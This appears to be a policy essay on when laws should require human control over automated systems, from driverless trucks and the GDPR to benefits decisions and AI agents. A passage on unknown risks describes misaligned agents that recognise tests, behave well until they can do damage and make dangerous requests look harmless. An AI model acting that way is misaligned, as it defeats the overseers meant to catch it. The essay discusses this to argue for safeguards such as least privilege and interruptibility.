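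| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight remains, in proportion to the risk | Understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No exemption for accuracy | Intervene, and according to official guidance do more than make a token gesture |
| California's AB 33 (inactive) | A report could recommend removing the operator, but only a new law could allow it | Operate the vehicle and shut it off |
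| Colorado's truck bill (vetoed) | The rule expires in September 2031 unless lawmakers renew it, after a safety review | Hold a commercial licence, monitor the truck and intervene |

Colorado's bill comes closest to a pure safety rule. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1286* (2026) required the State Patrol to study the rule's effect on safety and report by November 2030, ten months before the rule expired. If lawmakers did nothing, Colorado's human requirement would end, while the one in AB 33 would continue even if a report found driverless deliveries safe.

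But the Colorado bill required the person on board to sit in the driver's seat only if the truck carried hazardous materials. Otherwise they could sit anywhere in the cab, as long as they were prepared to intervene. Someone in the passenger seat or the sleeping berth would struggle to take the wheel in time, so this provision fits a rule meant to keep drivers employed better than one meant to prevent crashes.

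Boston's proposal would have ordered a study of how robotaxis affect ride-share drivers' jobs and banned the cars until the study was finished. Every car would still have needed a human operator after that, whatever the study found, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025).

California's rules for heavy trucks do let a company remove the human operator after enough testing. As proposed in April 2025, they required 500,000 miles of tests with an operator before a company could test without one, and another 500,000 before it could charge customers. That is enough to reveal frequent faults, but far too little to show how often the trucks would kill someone. On American roads, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, or about 0.006 per 500,000 miles. Even a fleet 50 times as deadly would have about a three-in-four chance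 of completing 500,000 miles without a death.

A rule that ignores the machine's performance could come from concern about accountability or jobs rather than attachment to control, because even an accurate machine can leave people with nobody to appeal to or put them out of work. Other parts of a rule can help show which reason lies behind it. Article 22 comes with a right to contest decisions, which fits accountability, and AB 33 required regulators to consult the state's labour agency about displaced workers, which fits concern about jobs. None of the rules in the table seems to require a human without also addressing safety, appeals or employment. Attachment to control would be the more likely explanation for a rule that did, although careless drafting could also produce one.

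By the same test, EASA's defense of Europe's two-pilot rule looks like a safety argument, because EASA would reconsider the rule if a machine could do the second pilot's work. The unions would not, so their defense looks less like one.

### Asking people to do what they can't

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance, and 10 concerned risk-assessment tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green found three approaches:

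- Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 does.
- Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion over the decision.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it. A right to human review after a decision helps only people who know about the right and have the means to use it, and the decision may already have harmed them.

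Discretion often makes decisions worse, as it did for most of the bail judges in the previous section. Green also cites a trial of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged about three times as many of the system's matches correct as actually were. "Meaningful" oversight is supposed to solve such problems, but the policies don't define it. Some guidance treats a reviewer's near-constant agreement with the machine as a sign that the decision is really automated.

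Reviewers who feel they must overrule a system to look independent may overturn correct decisions. Suppose the system gets 990 of 1,000 decisions right, and reviewers feel they must overrule 50. Even if they catch all 10 mistakes, they also overturn 40 correct decisions.

The AI Act tries to address overreliance by making overseers aware of it. Awareness probably won't be enough, because Green cites research that found automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also divides responsibility for reducing this bias unevenly between the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it.

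Policymakers rarely support these rules with evidence that oversight works, according to Green. When they mention research on how people use algorithms, it is usually to warn about overreliance. None of the policies required anyone to test how well people and the algorithm worked together before an agency started using it.

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

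The human in the loop may also take the blame for the system's mistakes. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers had to reject almost every match to avoid pursuing the wrong person. Such a tool might still give careful detectives useful leads, but the people who chose it knew how often it failed, and Green holds them more responsible than the officers who used it.

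Green's survey isn't a random sample of policies, and it predates the final AI Act and today's AI models. Its conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms also has exceptions. One evaluation in Allegheny County found that staff caught many of the algorithm's errors, and a few of the bail judges outperformed the algorithm they used. The evidence is a better reason to test whether oversight works in each setting than to assume that it always fails. Similarly, Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it.

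### Is a check worth having if it catches few errors?

Oversight could still be worth requiring if it made decisions more legitimate. A court that follows fair procedures has a claim to be obeyed even when it gets a case wrong, and people may think the same of a benefits office where a person hears their case. Green accepts part of this argument. Some decisions call for a person because they involve ethical judgement or unusual circumstances, and research has found that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair and feel dehumanised by them.

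The public seems to strongly support leaving decisions to humans, at least in medicine. Most of the hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues wanted doctors to have the final say, even over an equally accurate AI. The lopsided votes in Colorado suggest that politicians of both parties also favor requiring a human.

People who support oversight may assume it works. Patients who want a doctor to decide probably imagine one who examines the case, and might feel differently about one who clicks "approve" 200 times a day. If their trust depends on wrongly assuming careful review, a single scandal could destroy it. A speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

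Legitimacy is therefore a stronger reason to require appeals than to require routine sign-off. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 500 people. A clerk who barely looks at the refusals might correct 25 of them. If a fifth of the 500 appeal, and a proper hearing corrects 80% of those cases, 80 people get their money. The other 20 who appeal at least get an explanation from someone who could change the result. But 400 people never appeal, so a right to a hearing can't replace making the software more accurate.

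### Where AI agents fit in

None of these rules was written for AI agents, so whether they apply depends on what an agent does. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so an agent that screens job applicants would need human oversight from December 2027. A coding agent that tidies up a programmer's project generally wouldn't need it. Even the hiring agent wouldn't need someone to approve each step, because Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor, override and stop a system.

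Article 22 applies to decisions, but agents can also do harm in the steps before a decision. If a hiring agent rejects an applicant by itself, she may have a right to human intervention. But if it emails her medical records to the wrong person while arranging an interview, having a human make the final hiring decision, however carefully, would not have prevented the leak.

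## How should policy treat safety reasons and attachment to control?

A rule that requires human control for safety should last only as long as the evidence supports it. Accountability mostly requires ways to appeal decisions and assign liability, rather than human approval in advance. Policy should respect attachment to control as a preference, provided other people don't bear the risk. These principles are harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent's past record may not show the worst it could do.

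### Safety rules that can end

Lawmakers who require human control for safety should name the harm, show that a person reduces it, and decide in advance what evidence would end or change the requirement. They need to compare the machine plus a person with the machine alone.

Rules that require human control for safety also need a measure that can show, in a practical amount of driving, whether the control is still needed. Suppose a state requires an operator in driverless trucks until a company shows, with 95% confidence, that its trucks kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. If human drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, the trucks would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death. Injury crashes are far more common, so they would show a difference sooner. Waymo's benchmark implies about 3.8 per million miles for human drivers on its streets, or 19 in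 5 million miles. A fleet that had only 3 or 4 over that distance would almost certainly be safer by this measure. The state could use injury crashes to decide when the operator may leave, and keep counting deaths afterwards in case heavy trucks have fewer but worse crashes.

Lawmakers could also require a result instead of a human reviewer. A rule that a company must stop 90% of dangerous actions in a test, for example, would let the company use a human reviewer, an automatic one or both. Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to do something an algorithm does badly, forgetting that the combination has problems of its own. Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole system, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

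A rule requiring human involvement is tempting partly because it is easy to write and check. *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of EU policy, shares Green's concern about empty oversight and warns that human oversight could become "a value in itself".

### What is the person there to do?

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop can play. The last column of the table below shows which reason each role mainly serves.

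| Role | What the person does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias or decisions that don't fit the situation | Safety |
| Resilience | Takes over or shuts the system down in an emergency | Safety |
| Friction | Slows the system down | Safety |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Accountability |
| Accountability | Bears the liability or blame | Accountability |
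| Dignitary | Spares people from having only a machine judge them | Accountability or attachment |
| Stand-in | Shows that someone has considered human values | Public reassurance |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Protection of jobs |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Convenience |

They recommend that regulators state which role a person is meant to fill, because different roles need different people and working conditions. Someone who explains refusals to applicants needs time and patience, while someone who shuts down a faulty trading program may have only seconds.

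### Accountability without approval in advance

Many people would like a right to have a human decide their case. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looked for a general justification for such a right and didn't find one. Accuracy doesn't justify it, because machines are sometimes more accurate than people. Some critics object that machines act without reasons, but Huq replies that people build their reasons into the software when they choose its goals and data. Others want to be treated as individuals, but Huq answers that software can also take personal circumstances into account and that a human official can rely on generalisations.

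Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the software would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual performance standards. Some decisions would stay with people, including those with too little past data to learn from and those with an ethical element.

That second exception could be large. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so showing that humans decide badly isn't enough to justify replacing them. Even a routine question, such as whether someone had a good reason to quit a job, is partly moral. Language models can now draft a reasoned ruling on such a question, which they couldn't do when Huq wrote, but a well-written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

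Huq points out that humans take part in every automated decision at some stage, if only by designing the system, so the dispute is about when they should step in. This is useful even to people who reject the rest of the argument. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) favours a right to challenge the decision, alongside rules for the systems themselves. The right would be modelled on due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedures.

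Someone wrongly refused a loan needs an explanation they can use, an appeal to a person who can change the result, and someone liable for the mistake. None of these requires a clerk to approve every refusal in advance. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the human in the loop to the people who create the AI product. Those people can fix the software, while a clerk can only refuse to sign off on its decisions.

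If a decision could cause harm that can't be undone, the hearing should come before the decision takes effect, because an appeal would come too late. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it a month later, but no court can give back the months a child spent in care by mistake.

### Making room for attachment

Some people will still want a human adviser or a steering wheel when neither safety nor accountability requires one. They shouldn't have to prove that their choice is safer, but their preference is no reason to impose the same choice on everyone else. In the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues, some participants would pay to choose for themselves and others would pay to have someone else choose.

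An opt-out serves both groups, and it would also suit people who prefer machines. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that people claiming welfare might feel the same. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* considers it possible that the demand for humans will fade as people get used to AI, which would make an opt-out cheaper without any change in the law.

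Since many people never change a setting, the default should be what most informed users would choose, and switching should be easy.

Another option is to charge for human advisers. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, 10% of them want to talk to a human adviser, and each conversation costs the bank £20 more than one with software. Providing a human for everyone would cost an extra £2 million. Providing one only for those who ask would cost an extra £200,000, which the bank could recover by charging each of them £20 or every customer £2.

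A £20 fee is fair enough for a luxury, but not for a service people need. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" for an exception that lets elites deal with humans while everyone else gets automation, as in legal services and content moderation. In courts, hospitals and benefits offices, spreading the cost is better, because a poor person may want a human just as much as a rich person and have more to lose.

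### Should driving yourself stay legal?

People who drive for pleasure also endanger cyclists, who gain nothing from it. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. Until then, they think it is unethical to sell driverless cars. Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016) also finds a strong case for an eventual ban, because the freedom to take risks is easiest to defend when no one else is put at risk. It compares human-driven cars to cars without turn signals, which were normal before the 1940s but which nobody would now defend selling.

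People may accept the risk of human driving today only because avoiding it would mean giving up cars. They would lose that reason once a cheap and safer alternative exists. One could still argue that society can go on accepting the risk, since human driving won't have become any more dangerous. The disagreement is then about the price of the alternative and what else people would lose, especially those who love driving and those who live where no driverless car operates.

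Another reply appeals to liberty. The former German constitutional judge Udo di Fabio said in an interview with Volkswagen that people should be able to decide whether to give up control of the car, according to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020). Even if a constitution protects that choice, it may still allow conditions such as driving tests and speed limits, as it does now.

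A toll would be milder than a ban. R Street, an American think tank, suggests starting with tolls on human-driven vehicles in congested areas and expects some roads to be reserved for self-driving vehicles over time. Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how large a safety toll might be. On those figures, average human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars, or about 0.031 more a year for someone who drives 10,000 miles. If half of these extra crashes hurt someone outside the driver's car, at an invented cost of $100,000 each, the driver imposes costs of about $1,600 a year on others, or 16 cents a mile.

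A careful driver would owe less, and insurers could adjust the charge. But a toll doesn't protect the cyclist from drivers who are willing to pay it, and it is hardest on people with low incomes. It also wouldn't make sense on motorways or country roads, where Waymo's record provides little evidence.

Cars could also stop more of their drivers' mistakes. R Street cites an estimate that collision-avoidance systems could prevent one in three fatal crashes. Drivers would keep the pleasure of driving, and the safety gap that justifies a ban would shrink. Sparrow and Howard are much less hopeful about the reverse arrangement, in which the car drives and an ordinary person supervises it, because they expect it to be dangerous in practice. If they are right, a steering wheel kept for emergencies is harder to defend on safety grounds than many people assume.

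The evidence does not yet support a general ban on human driving. A city where driverless rides are cheap and have a good safety record could reasonably restrict human driving on its busiest streets. Enthusiasts could still drive elsewhere, and they could use private tracks even if a wider ban came later.

### Risks missing from the record

People who insist on control may be right about dangers that past data don't show. A machine can work well for years and then fail in a way nobody has seen before. A safety rule that ends when the record looks good may therefore end too early.

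This objection is more serious for AI agents than for cars, partly because many agents run on the same model and can fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one company has a failure each day, and regulators quickly learn the rate. If a shared flaw causes all the failures, every agent fails at once on about one day in 1,000. The average number of failures is the same, but regulators have a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing none in the first 500 days. The damage may also be permanent, for example if the agents delete data or send money to thieves.

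An agent might also be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend. If it can tell when someone is testing it, it could behave well until it has a chance to do damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

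Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the claim for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

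If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that reassurance weakens with each more capable model. Regulators should therefore ask for new evidence when a developer replaces the model, even if the agent keeps its name and its good record. They can't yet set a numerical threshold for misalignment because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Setting a fixed date for reviewing the rule is more realistic for now.

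Worry about unknown risks also needs a limit. Nobody can prove that an unknown danger is absent, so the worry could justify any restriction forever. One way to limit it is to ask whether a proposed control would still work if the feared failure happened.

Having a person approve every step does badly by that standard. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, and a misaligned agent could make its requests look harmless. If 1,000 agents failed together, each reviewer would have to notice the failure separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that people asked to allow an action often can't see how much authority they are delegating.

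Limits on authority are more reliable. An agent with no access to a client's database can't delete it, even if it tries to or an attacker tricks it into trying, so nobody needs to estimate the odds of either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes "least privilege", giving an agent only the access it needs, among ten principles for managing agents. Such limits can still fail if the agent finds a flaw in the software that enforces them.

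Interruptibility is another of the ten principles. *Authorization Architectures* argues that users must be able to withdraw permission in the middle of a task, and that doing so must block the agent's next action. A consent screen at the start of the task provides neither safeguard. But a user may stop an agent too late, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed. Limits on an agent's authority are most valuable against harms that happen too fast for anyone to stop.

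Reviewing an agent's plan can reveal that it has misunderstood its goal before it takes hundreds of steps, but the review won't stop an agent that later departs from the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that people often contribute most at decision points and when something unusual happens. It leaves open the right threshold for involving them, especially when one person supervises many agents.

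Unknown risks are a good reason to keep human control over agents, but mostly through limits, a working way to stop them, and review of their plans. Policy should require human approval only for the few actions that are both serious and irreversible.

### A coding agent

The harm a coding agent does usually falls on its user, her employer or their clients, so the law has little reason to make her approve each command. The programmer in the earlier example could read the agent's plan, let it work on a copy of the project, and approve only the commands she couldn't undo.

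*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always asking before an irreversible action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and giving more scrutiny to actions that are new, expensive or affect other people. That could still mean dozens of prompts a day. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes reducing that number by having the agent prefer drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the agent can delete 40 files without asking, then request approval once before emptying the bin.

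If the programmer simply likes approving commands, she should be able to. Keeping manual mode costs Anthropic little, and when she works for herself, the time she spends on approvals is her own. An employer who pays for that time can reasonably object. The law has more reason to step in when an agent works on software that runs a hospital or a power grid, because patients and households then bear the risk. Even then, regulators should first ask what the agent can access and how quickly staff can stop it.

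### An agent that spends money

A spending limit protects a shopper and takes much less of their time than approving every purchase. If a customer sets a weekly limit of £200, a faulty or hijacked agent can't spend more than that in a week.

If a million customers use the same agent, an attacker who hijacks it for all of them could take £200 million in a week. Individual customers have little reason to guard against that total, so regulators should require payment companies to look for unusual patterns across customers and to be able to stop an agent everywhere at once. A one-day delay on payments to new recipients would give the companies time to do both.

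Customers also need to know who pays for mistakes, since many people who use AI for their finances overestimate their right to redress. One fair rule would be for the provider to refund only purchases that broke the customer's instructions. If the customer asked for running shoes under £100 and the agent spent £150, the provider would refund the purchase, but it would not refund a pair within the budget because the customer disliked the colour. This rule would require a record of the instructions and a way to settle disputes.

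Some customers will want to approve every payment anyway. Since this takes them a little time and puts nobody else at risk, providers should offer the option free.

### An agent that decides on benefits

People claiming benefits can't take their claim elsewhere, and a wrongful refusal can leave them without money for food, so they have the strongest case for access to a human who can change the result.

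Nevada planned to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). The software would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. Nevada aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If a referee disagreed with the software, the department would investigate the discrepancy.

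Under this plan, a referee can agree by signing, but a referee who disagrees must rewrite the ruling and face an investigation. Referees with a backlog would have good reason to agree. Investigating disagreements could still help the department improve the software, so it should keep investigating them, but it should also investigate a random sample of the rulings that referees signed unchanged.

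The department could save time without rushing the hard cases. Suppose it has 10,000 appeals, which would take referees 30,000 hours at three hours each. If the software granted the 6,000 clearest appeals by itself, referees could spend three hours on each of the other 4,000, or 12,000 hours in total. Signing all 10,000 rulings at five minutes each would take only 833 hours, but five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript. Some automatic grants would be wrong and cost public money. Auditors could check a sample to estimate how much.

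Claimants who want a person to handle their case simply because they prefer a person should also be able to ask for one without paying, for the same reasons that a fee is unfair in any essential service. Those who prefer software could use it and still appeal to a referee.

### Making the agency prove its case

Under Green's "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight works, before adopting such a system. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the system later did harm, attention would fall on the agency's leaders and the vendor instead of the referee who signed the ruling.

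This fits what a safety rule should require, but gathering the evidence can take a lot of work. An agency needs roughly 100 of the software's mistakes to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share that referees catch. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, someone would have to decide 5,000 cases again to find that many, which would take 15,000 hours at three hours each. Planting 100 known mistakes among real cases would take far less time, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

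Delay can also harm people. If the software would prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals a year, a six-month review would let about 1,000 of them happen. The review would prevent about as many if the software would instead add 2,000 a year. Nobody knows which is true before testing, so a small trial with full appeal rights is usually better than adopting the software immediately or waiting a long time.

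The public may also reject a good tool. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from the community, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had other concerns they were entitled to weigh, such as fairness between neighbourhoods. Officials who put such a choice to the public should publish an estimate of how many defective pipes, or wrongful refusals, each option would leave.
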